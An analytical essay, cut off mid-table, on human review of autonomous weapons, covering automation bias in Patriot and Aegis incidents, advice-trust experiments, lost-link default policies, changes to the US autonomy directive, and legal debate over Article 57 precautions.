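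A new shift had taken over in the ship's combat centre while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the ship's identification system was malfunctioning, so they saw the jets as unknown contacts. The data link that shares aircraft positions was also unreliable, and the radar plane overhead had problems too. If a display shows "no reply" both when an aircraft is silent and when the equipment is broken, it gives the operator no reason to doubt the reading.

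The poor picture only partly explains the mistake. The operators and the machine lacked some of the same information, but the operators had other information that they failed to put together. Investigators found that the crew should have recognized the jets as friendly from "multiple data points", and that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. They concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him.

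### Staying alert for rare errors

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of the coalition aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. This rate is rough because some flights passed no battery and others passed several.

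Two of the 11 engagements were wrong, even though the error rate was only one in 20,000. Because the system was nearly always right, most operators would never see a mistake, but they had to stay ready for one.

The same ratio makes a missing reply to an identification signal weak evidence of an enemy missile. If 1% of friendly aircraft failed to reply, there would be about 40 silent friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. (The 1% is invented, but the Board found that the main identification system had performed "very poorly".) An operator would not suspect all 40, because speed and course would rule out many of them. But the aircraft in Kuwait also met the flight criteria, so the missing reply completed the wrong classification.

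Better software can make the operator's job harder. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose software is wrong in 5% of cases and the operator catches 80% of its errors, leaving 1% of cases wrong. If an upgrade cuts the software's error rate to 1%, but the operator becomes complacent and catches only 30% of errors, 0.7% of cases are still wrong. This improvement is far smaller than the fivefold gain that the software's test results would suggest.

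Skills also fade if people don't use them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that the officers who control Patriot firing had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". According to Hawley, the underlying design problem was that the developers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, but gave little attention to what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them.

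The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, but Hawley's account of a later trial suggests that this is hard to achieve. The Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post meant to give operators a better picture. Attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Giving people a bigger role had not solved the problem, but training for the test had gone badly, so the result doesn't show that the larger command post was a bad idea.

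### Experiments on advice and trust

Accident inquiries can show how a crew made a mistake, but not how often crews decide correctly. Experiments can show both, although under much easier conditions.

The largest relevant study is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

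Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the advice was right.

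In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from the algorithm, those who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know nothing or a lot. People changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, when they were least able to check the advice.

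A changed answer is not always a mistake, though. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, or 53%, where guessing would give 50%, so it was reasonable for them to listen to an adviser described as well trained. The experiment is better evidence of who takes advice from machines than of how trained operators would perform.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

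| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of the rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of the rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. This result is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

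The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret, and the 44% is weak evidence that cadets distrust AI. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted rounds in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, which should produce about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet, and many of the supposed rejections may be cases where cadets kept a correct answer. Kahn and colleagues also concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own judgement.

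The comparison with the public also has limits. The public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadet survey. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus for taking part. They also knew more about AI than the public and were better at the task. The model adjusts for these differences, but it can't establish that West Point's training caused the result. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

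In both experiments the advice appears to have been wrong about half the time, which is very different from reviewing software that makes one mistake in thousands of cases. The cadets' study also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people who got no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. Participants weren't under fire, and no one would die if they answered wrongly. A low rate of automation bias in a 12-minute survey is therefore weak evidence of how operators would perform in the fourth hour of a night watch.

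### Lavender

Kahn and colleagues report that the Israeli military has used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reporting claimed that the people who reviewed its recommendations had only seconds to decide on each strike. If so, the reviewers could have done little more than check a name.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim is probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. This is a judgement about the reporting rather than a finding of their own, since they make it in a footnote and put the wider controversy outside the scope of their paper. Records of how long reviewers spent on each case and how many recommendations they refused would help to settle the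 matter, but none appear to be public.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If reviewers had only seconds, giving them more time might have prevented some wrongful strikes. If commanders had accepted a low standard of confidence, careful reviewers applying that standard would still have approved many of the same targets. For example, if commanders accept identifications at 90% confidence and the software is well calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 identifications at that level will be wrong. Reviewers with no further information cannot find those 100, however long they look. Both accounts could be partly true, since a low standard makes a quick review look sufficient.

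### What makes a review real

A review is real if the operator could discover that the recommendation is wrong and act on that discovery. This depends on what the operator knows, how much time and attention they have, and what happens to them if they refuse. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

The best-supported way to help operators decide well is to give them independent information. The British inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. On the Gettysburg, the operators needed to know that their identification equipment was faulty. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to check a machine's output for themselves. It also found that explanations from the machine can increase misplaced trust if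 they are too simple or too demanding. A second camera or a report from another unit is therefore likely to help more than the software's written justification of its own answer.

Designers can also ask operators to record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation. Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither compared it with showing the recommendation first, so they don't measure how much it helps. The record would at least show whether the operator had a view of the case before agreeing with the machine.

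The Tornado case is the clearest evidence that *adequate time* matters, because a short delay would probably have corrected the classification without help from the crew. But extra time helps only if something can change in the meantime. An operator who spends five minutes looking at the same blurred photograph may just become more confident in a guess.

*Caseload* determines how much time an operator has for each case. At 20 cases an hour, an operator has three minutes for each, and at 200, 18 seconds. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. A team of 20 using it achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the staff reduction may have been in clerical work, so it doesn't prove that people thought less about each target.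 But an army that processes as many targets with a hundredth of the staff has to show how they still have time to review them. No one seems to have published a limit, based on tests with military operators, on how many attack decisions a person can review in an hour.

Operators need *freedom to refuse* in practice as well as in the rules. Hawley describes a Patriot culture that emphasised trusting the system "without question". An operator trained in that culture could refuse to fire, but would have to go against years of instruction in less than a minute. Other people in the room also need to be able to object. Janes quotes the Navy's finding that a "lack of forceful backup" on the Gettysburg contributed to the misidentification, which suggests that crew members did not challenge the decision strongly enough. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's procedures call for more trust in an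 algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decision, not the operator's bias.

The evidence for letting operators refuse comes from accidents rather than controlled comparisons, and the Vincennes shows that people can use that freedom badly. Operators will learn to approve engagements if an army punishes only refusals that turn out to be wrong, and to refuse them if it punishes only wrongful engagements. Reviewing a sample of approvals and refusals, whatever their outcome, would make it easier to see whether operators had good reasons at the time.

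*Test cases* are the most direct way to find out whether operators are checking anything. Supervisors can plant known errors in exercises, with the weapon unable to fire, and count how many the operators catch. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Lyell and Coiera found that people who see an aid fail from time to time are less likely to follow it blindly. This gives some indirect support for planting occasional errors, though that is not the same as using an aid whose accuracy really varies.

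A low refusal rate can't replace tests with planted errors. If the software is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, a careful operator and one who approves everything will both approve nearly every attack. In a test with 20 planted errors, the operator who approves everything misses all 20, while one who catches 90% of errors misses two on average. The careful operator has only about a 12% chance of catching all 20, so supervisors should not treat a single miss as negligence.

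## What happens when time is short or the link is lost?

Even a careful operator can't correct an error if their answer arrives too late. The operator may be busy with another case, an enemy may be jamming the radio link, or the sensors may pick up the target only seconds before impact. A referral policy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a default action, which is what the weapon does when nobody answers in time. For example, "Refer every small boat to the operator" doesn't specify what the ship in the strait should do about the fishing boat if the operator is dealing with the aircraft.

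### What silence means

Approval and veto differ mainly in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator answers every case in time, both should lead to the same attacks. Without an answer, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, which risks missing a threat, while a weapon subject to veto goes ahead, which risks a wrongful attack.

Suppose an aircraft is 90% likely to be an attack drone and no operator responds. With the earlier illustrative weights (100 for a wrongful engagement, 20 for a missed threat), the expected harm is 18 under approval and 10 under veto. If the aircraft is only 70% likely to be an attack drone, the expected harm is 14 under approval and 30 under veto. Veto is therefore better for strong identifications and approval for doubtful ones, provided that the confidence figures are right.

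An operator's silence is also ambiguous. Under veto, the operator may have studied the case and agreed, may never have seen it, or may have sent a stop order that jamming blocked. The weapon attacks in all three situations. Designers can reduce the ambiguity by having the system test the link regularly and prompt the operator to confirm receipt of each case. The policy can then allow more time for a case the operator is still considering than for one that never arrived.

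### Four default actions

The default can be more varied than attacking or holding fire.

| Default | What the weapon does | Error it mainly risks | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps watching and does not attack | Missed threat | Targets that will still be there later |
| Withdraw | Breaks off and leaves or disarms | Missed threat, even if an answer comes soon afterwards | Places where civilians may be nearby |
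| Continue | Completes the attack on a target that a person already chose | Wrongful engagement, if the scene has changed or the software has lost the target | Very short gaps between choice and impact |
| Act on onboard judgement | Selects and attacks targets by itself | Wrongful engagement, if the software misclassifies something | Fast attacks by objects that little else resembles |

Aircraft can hold only temporarily. A drone circling over a road will run out of fuel or battery, so its policy needs a further default for when that happens. A ship under missile attack will be hit if it holds.

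Different cases can have different defaults. The ship in the strait might act on onboard judgement against the missile, hold fire on the aircraft, and turn away from the boat while it waits for the operator.

An enemy can also exploit a default. If drones withdraw whenever they lose contact, the enemy can protect a target with a jammer. If they switch to onboard judgement instead, the enemy can end human control of an attack by jamming the link. Officials could describe a policy as one of human approval even if it requires approval only while the link works and allows onboard judgement when it fails. If the link fails on 30% of missions, software alone decides the attacks on those missions, which would probably include many against the best-defended targets, where jamming is heaviest.

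### A time budget for ten missiles

A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 27 kilometres away will arrive in 90 seconds. If ten such missiles appear together and an operator needs 20 seconds to decide on each, the operator will have time for only four.

Even this is generous, because the ship also needs time to classify each object and for its own interceptor to reach the missile. If *D* is the detection distance, *v* the missile's speed, *r* the time the ship needs for everything except the operator's decisions, and *t* the time per decision, the operator can settle

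(*D*/*v* − *r*) ÷ *t*

cases, rounded down. If *r* is 30 seconds, the operator can settle three. If the radar also detects the missiles at half the distance, they arrive in 45 seconds, leaving 15 for decisions, and the operator can't finish even one.

With the simple budget of 90 seconds, requiring approval would leave at least six missiles unopposed. A veto would let the ship fire at all ten objects, but the operator could still examine only four. Suppose one of the ten is a friendly aircraft. An operator who examines them in random order has a 40% chance of reaching the aircraft in time. If the operator catches 80% of the errors they examine, they would save the aircraft only 32% of the time.

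The ship could add operators, and three could cover all ten cases if they divided them without confusion. A single operator could also cover all ten by spending nine seconds on each, but Hawley estimated that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about that long. Another option is to treat the whole raid as one case and decide it in 20 seconds, but a friendly jet among the missiles would then get the same decision as the missiles.

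A hybrid policy can use the same time better. If seven of the ten objects clearly match the target profile of an anti-ship missile, pre-set rules can decide those, which leaves the operator 60 seconds of work on the three doubtful ones. The operator still can't correct the error if one of the seven clearly matches the profile but isn't a missile.

A strike on a stationary building usually leaves hours for review, and an operator working at the same pace would need only 200 seconds to review ten buildings. Waiting can also improve the decision. Suppose an hour's observation would cut the chance that the building is the wrong target from 5% to 2%, and there is a 2% chance that the military target inside leaves during that hour. With the same weights, waiting reduces the expected harm from a wrongful engagement by 3 and adds about 0.4 from a missed threat. The calculation would change if the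 people inside were about to launch a missile.

### Deadlines that planners create

The defender can extend the missile's deadline only by detecting the missile sooner. Other deadlines come from plans. If a commander orders strikes on 100 buildings in a day and one review desk works around the clock, the desk has about 14 minutes to review each building. If the order is for 1,000 buildings, it has 86 seconds for each, slightly less than the missile allows. The reviewer may feel the same pressure as someone responding to the missile, but the commander could allow about ten minutes per building by spreading the 1,000 strikes over a week.

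Planners can have good reasons to act quickly. Striking supply depots before the enemy can empty them may shorten a battle, and a mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes. Companies also sell speed as an advantage in itself. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", a concept from the American company Scale AI in which AI systems would plan and carry out multi-step actions and give commanders a "decision advantage at every echelon of command".

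Planners can distinguish the two kinds of deadline by asking what would happen if the operator's answer came ten minutes late. The missile would already have hit the ship, while most of the strikes on the 1,000 buildings would just happen ten minutes later. When planners chose the tempo themselves, they may have good reason to add reviewers or lengthen the campaign, but they have only a weak reason to skip the review of a doubtful case.

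American policy partly reflects this difference. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases are exempt from senior review only when the enemy imposes the deadline or sends more weapons than people can handle. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the separate exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. A designer of those weapons can therefore avoid the review without showing that time would be short.

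### Jamming in Ukraine

A remotely piloted drone usually sends video to its operator by radio and receives commands in return. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies so that the receiver can't separate the signal from the noise. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so if a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from an equally powerful jammer, the jamming signal it receives is 100 times as strong as the operator's. Jammers near the target therefore tend to break the link near the end of the flight, when the operator would make or confirm the decision to attack.

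Both sides in Ukraine have responded by putting more guidance on board their drones. Russia's V2U, which entered use in February 2025 according to Just Security, and the Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb four months later could both keep flying without a pilot's signal. Of the two, only the V2U reportedly selects its own targets.

Drones have become important enough to make jamming worthwhile. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story from September 2026, attributes an estimated 70% of Russian casualties to drones. That figure covers all drones, so it doesn't show how many attacked without a working link. The two examples of onboard guidance in Ukraine in Just Security's July 2026 article are from 2025. They show that both armies had started to use it, but not how common it has become.

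Jamming also justifies some kinds of onboard software better than others. A drone that loses its link halfway needs software to navigate, and one that loses it in the final seconds needs software to follow the chosen target. A drone needs to select a target itself only if nobody could choose one before the link failed, for example because the drone was searching a large area. Many drones could therefore cope with jamming while a human still chooses every target.

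Armies can also protect the link instead of replacing the operator. A munition that trails a wire back to its operator is immune to radio jamming, though the wire limits its range. The US directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator steers manually in this way.

### Switchblade 600

Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, used the "continue" default: they could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their link. The main safeguard was that the operator gave up control only for the final dive, which left little time between the human choice and the impact.

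If the dive takes ten seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second can cover 15 metres before the munition arrives. That may be enough to bring a civilian into danger, but the scene will have changed little since the operator last saw it. In the 20 minutes the drones needed to reach the scattered tanks, the same person could walk 1.8 kilometres. "Continue" is therefore a much riskier default for a long flight than for a final dive, even if the software tracks equally well in both.

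Losing the link for even ten seconds takes away the operator's chance to call off the attack if, for example, a child runs towards the vehicle. A designer could let the munition abort by itself when it detects people nearby, but this would rely on software for a kind of judgement about context that nobody has publicly shown to be reliable.

The policy must also specify what happens if the software loses the chosen target behind smoke or a building. If the software searches for the nearest similar vehicle, it is selecting a new target, so "continue" has become "act on onboard judgement". A stricter policy would make the munition abort unless it could confirm that it had found the same vehicle. This would waste some munitions by aborting attacks on targets that were still there.

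### The lost-communications clause

The Pentagon used to have a specific rule for lost links. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons applied it to semi-autonomous weapons carried by or integrated with uncrewed platforms. The directive required these weapons to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A 2017 revision made only administrative changes and left the clause in place.

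Under this clause, a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link could hold, withdraw or continue against a target its operator had already chosen, but it couldn't use onboard judgement to find a new one. A Switchblade that pursued the vehicle its operator had selected would have complied.

In its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense removed the clause from the paragraph on semi-autonomous weapons and put no equivalent sentence elsewhere.

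The practical change is smaller than it seems. A drone programmed to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs approval from senior officials. The 2012 directive also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its standard conditions, so neither version completely bans a fallback to onboard judgement.

The 2023 text is weaker on faults. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to engage. The old clause also covered a drone that was never meant to choose its own targets but started doing so when its link failed. Testers could check for this by cutting the link and watching what the drone did. The 2023 text lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but it relies on the general duty to minimise failures, which is a less definite standard for testers.

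Both versions require a weapon to break off or obtain operator input when it reaches one of its limits, but this rule only partly fills the gap. A weapon without a link can't get that input, so it has to break off. But a weapon that loses contact five minutes into a one-hour mission may still be within all its limits.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments and then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, doesn't mention the missing clause in his notes on the revised paragraph. He had said that he would comment only on the most significant changes, so he may have thought the deletion minor. The Pentagon could restore the clause in the update that the White House ordered in June 2026, or in one of the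 yearly reviews that CSIS says must follow.

Scharre explains that the 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons required people to be at the same site as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that operators supervise over a network. If that network fails and the weapon keeps firing, the operators no longer have a veto, whatever the weapon's official category.

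### Speed and accidental escalation

Supporters of faster weapons argue that competition will remove humans from the decision whether or not anyone wants this. If one side's weapons decide in a second and the other's wait 20 seconds for approval, the slower side may lose its weapons before it can use them. Both sides might prefer that people decide, but each fears being the only one to wait. A promise to wait for approval would be hard to verify because an autonomous attack can look the same from outside as one a person controls, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 showed.

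The argument is convincing for the ten missiles, but people often extend it much further. When US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times. His remark seems to be mainly about how quickly the armed forces get new weapons, because he went on to talk about cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, and the command's job is to build and supply autonomous systems. An army that buys drones quickly can still let its operators take an hour to decide whether to strike a building.

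Critics reply that faster decisions make accidental escalation more likely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that AI researchers and international organisations have long warned that such weapons could quickly escalate wars. For example, one side's software could mistake a patrol aircraft for an attacker and fire. The other side's software would then correctly detect a real attack and fire back. The exchange may be well under way before anyone can find the first system's error.

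A hypothetical standoff shows how much a pause might help. Two fleets face each other for 100 days, and each fleet's software has a 0.1% chance per day of a false alarm serious enough to start an exchange of fire.

| Who checks alarms before firing | Chance of an accidental exchange in 100 days |
|---|---|
| Neither fleet | 18% |
| One fleet, whose operators stop 80% of its false alarms | 11% |
| Both fleets, whose operators each stop 80% | 4% |

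A fleet that keeps its operators lowers the risk even if its rival doesn't do the same, which partly answers the claim that restraint is pointless unless everyone adopts it. But the table leaves out the danger of waiting during a real attack. If a surprise attack is likely and would destroy the fleet within a minute, its commander might reasonably accept the higher risk of an accident. The operators may also stop far fewer than 80% of false alarms, especially if they see the same faulty data as the software.

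There appears to be no public case of autonomous weapons on opposing sides starting or widening a war by reacting to each other, so the critics' argument relies on a plausible mechanism rather than a record of accidents. The claim that competition will force humans out is also a prediction, and militaries have sometimes resisted the pressure. For example, the US Navy normally requires a person to act before Aegis fires, although the system has had an automatic mode for decades.

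Much of the disagreement depends on what the weapon is firing at. Shooting down a missile that is 30 seconds away must be quick, and if the identification is right, it destroys only the missile. Striking the base that launched it is far more likely to widen the war, and the base will usually still be there in an hour. A commander can therefore let software intercept missiles but require a person to approve any return strike. This would slow the chain of automatic retaliation, but the software could still mistake an aircraft with people on board for a missile and shoot it down.

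## What do the law of war and governments require?

A commander could let software intercept missiles but have a person approve any return strike, though the law of war might not require that approval. The main legal dispute is whether people may make all their judgements before activating a weapon or must also decide particular cases. No treaty clearly answers this, and governments disagree.

The dispute centres on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, including verifying targets and calling off unlawful attacks. They only have to take precautions that are "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but lawyers on both sides of the dispute treat these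 precautions as customary law, which binds the country too.

### Judging every possible strike at activation

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC accepts that someone may activate a weapon that then finds its own target, but sets a demanding condition. It doesn't argue that a person must approve each strike. The March 2026 edition adds a summary and small edits but makes the same argument.

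The argument starts from the premise that the law places its duties on human beings, who must therefore judge whether an attack is lawful. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can respond to a sensor reading with a strike without further human approval. The user must therefore judge, at activation, every strike the weapon could make, whatever might trigger it, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody can do this for an open-ended list of possibilities, so the user has to limit the targets, area and duration until the list is short enough to assess.

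The missile rule on the hypothetical warship could pass this test, because the crew can see what is nearby and hardly anything else flies like an anti-ship missile. An attack on the scattered tanks would probably fail it, because a commander would have to judge the strikes in advance, when a tank could be beside any house, barn or school within about 140 square kilometres.

The type of target matters for the same reason. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature, while others become military objectives only through their use, location or intended purpose. The ICRC's example is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only during that use. A weapon that responds to the sound and shape of a military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that searches for utility trucks borrowed by soldiers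 may well strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and to ban those that target people. It warns that using large numbers of weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury could breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

The ICRC also has to settle when an "attack" begins. It treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation. If an attack began only when the sensors found a target, the attacker's duties would arise when no human was involved. The ICRC compares activation to laying a mine, since a 1996 treaty on mines applies several rules from the moment someone puts the mine in place. The comparison is useful, but the ICRC also argues that humans must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation, which won't persuade anyone who doubts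 that humans must make them.

Advance judgement is necessary on this view, but the ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack can't be sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues after they are issued. Users therefore need to be able to watch the weapon and switch it off. If they can't, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself, although this doesn't replace the user's other precautions.

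An attacker also can't use the weapon's speed as an excuse. The ICRC thinks the law may require an army attacking a building to use a slower weapon that lets an operator call off the strike, rather than an autonomous one that nobody can stop, if the slower weapon is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. This comes close to a legal duty to refer some decisions to an operator. It could apply to many strikes on buildings, but would rarely apply to a missile 30 seconds from a ship.

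Judging strikes in advance also makes proportionality harder to assess. If an army sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of an attack on one air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the commander may weigh each strike in light of that whole attack. If the strikes are unconnected, each needs its own assessment. A commander can't justify heavy civilian harm around one isolated truck by pointing to the military value of 50 other targets the weapons might find.

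The ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful whatever the mission, if its users can't understand or predict what it will do well enough to direct it at a specific military objective. It thinks this probably covers weapons that keep learning after activation. A state that changes how a weapon selects targets, including by retraining it between missions, must review its legality again. This would be a heavy burden for an army that retrains its recognition software every few weeks.

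### The case against a duty of human judgement

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, disagrees with the ICRC's first premise. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it. On his reading, the law would allow a weapon to do the analysis if it could do so at least as well as a person. He thinks lawyers should ask for the "best application possible" of the rules instead of the "best application humanly possible".

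The words "those who plan or decide" seem to refer to people. Jensen responds with the history of the phrase. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that it might place a burden on junior soldiers that belonged with their superiors. Other delegations shared the worry, but a very large majority wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat. Jensen concludes that the phrase covers all levels of command, and in particular the people who order autonomous weapons into battle. Those people can plan and decide beforehand.

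This history shows that the duty isn't limited to whoever fires the weapon, but it doesn't show that the delegates would have let software take over the rest of it, because they were arguing about which humans should carry the duty. The British military manual applies the duty to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. If software now exercises the discretion that the soldier used to have, the manual's discretion test doesn't identify anyone who takes over the soldier's part of the duty.

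Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had argued similarly in *"Out of the Loop"* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013) that a weapon is not unlawful merely because no human controls the particular engagement, since people still decide how to program it and when to launch it. They accepted that software was unlikely to judge military advantage well in the near future. They suggested that people could set cautious limits on civilian harm in advance for different types of target, and adjust them as the battle changed. Arkin's ethical governor used a table of this kind, and both approaches face the difficulty of deciding who sets the limits.

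Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who objects that terms such as "excessive" may be vague by design, so that people can use their experience and later have to defend their choices. Software that learns from examples needs someone to label each example precisely, which is very hard when the law is vague. Jensen regards this as a possible technical limitation, not a legal bar. But if nobody can produce the labels, the legal permission has little practical value.

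Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and Jensen also writes that militaries must make sure an autonomous system can exercise it. He belonged to the group of experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law of cyber operations. The group found that the people involved may never ignore the effects of their operations on civilians. So even Jensen doesn't think instructions written before launch are enough. In his account, humans may finish their part in advance because the machine continues the analysis during the mission.

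Jensen and the ICRC differ less over current weapons than their language suggests. Without public evidence that a weapon can reliably recognise surrender or civilians, one sent to hunt for soldiers in a city would probably be ruled out under either view. If a future weapon demonstrably made fewer mistakes than people, Jensen would allow it to judge the cases it encountered, but the ICRC would still insist on a human assessment.

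Supporters of advance judgement also point out that the person who releases a weapon often adds little to the decision. Jensen describes a scenario from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot flies out to bomb an enemy position after a targeting team, including a lawyer, has reviewed it. Much of the human judgement comes before take-off. But the team has reviewed a particular position, while a commander who approves a target profile has not reviewed any particular object. The scenario therefore supports advance judgement about known targets better than advance judgement about whatever a weapon may find.

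### What it means to select a target

The distinction between a known target and a type of target is central to the work of Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) starts with how armed forces choose targets in practice.

In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, political leaders approve the sets of targets that planners may consider. Analysts find possible targets within those sets, gather intelligence about them and propose them. Reviewers check the intelligence and whether each target is lawful, and planners rank those that pass. The commander approves a final list. Just before an attack, the people carrying it out must still confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one on the list. Targets that appear unexpectedly go through a shorter version of the same steps.

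Selection is therefore a series of choices that narrows a large pool of possible targets. Sari argues that even an autonomous weapon makes only some of these choices. With the Harpy, people choose radars as the type of target, supply a library of hostile signals and set the search area. The weapon then finds a signal, matches it to the library and attacks. He thinks it is currently unrealistic to expect a deployed weapon to make all the choices, because it would need something like the computing power and intelligence data of a headquarters.

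He then divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, checking its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one already assessed. He calls the last part *individuation*. People can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that decision doesn't establish that what a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

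Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at activation if the weapon will find its own target, because the duty concerns the specific person or object it will attack. This contradicts the ICRC's claim that the user can and must make the whole assessment at activation. The same problem affects proportionality, since attackers have to know what they are attacking before they can weigh the expected harm.

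There is considerable support for applying the duty to verify targets to each individual target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I refers to "the objectives to be attacked". In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that the general character of an area did not make attacks there lawful, and required a case-by-case distinction between civilian and military targets. Danish and Norwegian military manuals also state that attackers must keep checking a target until they strike, even if it is on an approved list.

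These authorities show that someone or something has to check that the general permission covers the particular object. They do not establish that a human must make this final check, and none of them was about a weapon that finds its own targets. The need for the check creates a difficulty for the ICRC, because after activation either the software does part of the verification, which the ICRC's ban on delegating legal judgement seems to rule out, or that part is not done.

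The ICRC could reply that the software performs only the technical task of matching sensor readings to a profile, and that the legal judgement lies in the human decision to rely on that match. This argument works fairly well for an anti-ship missile over open sea, where an object that matches the profile is almost certainly a lawful target. It doesn't work for the fishing boat, because even a perfect match to "small crewed boat" doesn't establish whether the boat is a lawful target. A hybrid policy offers another solution, since an operator can complete the verification when a match isn't enough to establish that a target is lawful.

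### How sure an attacker must be

The law of war requires attackers to make feasible efforts to verify their targets. States chose this standard at the 1974–77 conference, rejecting an absolute duty to identify targets correctly. Sari shows that official guidance still varies widely on how much doubt an attacker may accept.

| Source of the standard | Certainty needed before an attack |
|---|---|
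| ICRC commentary on the Protocol (1987) | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
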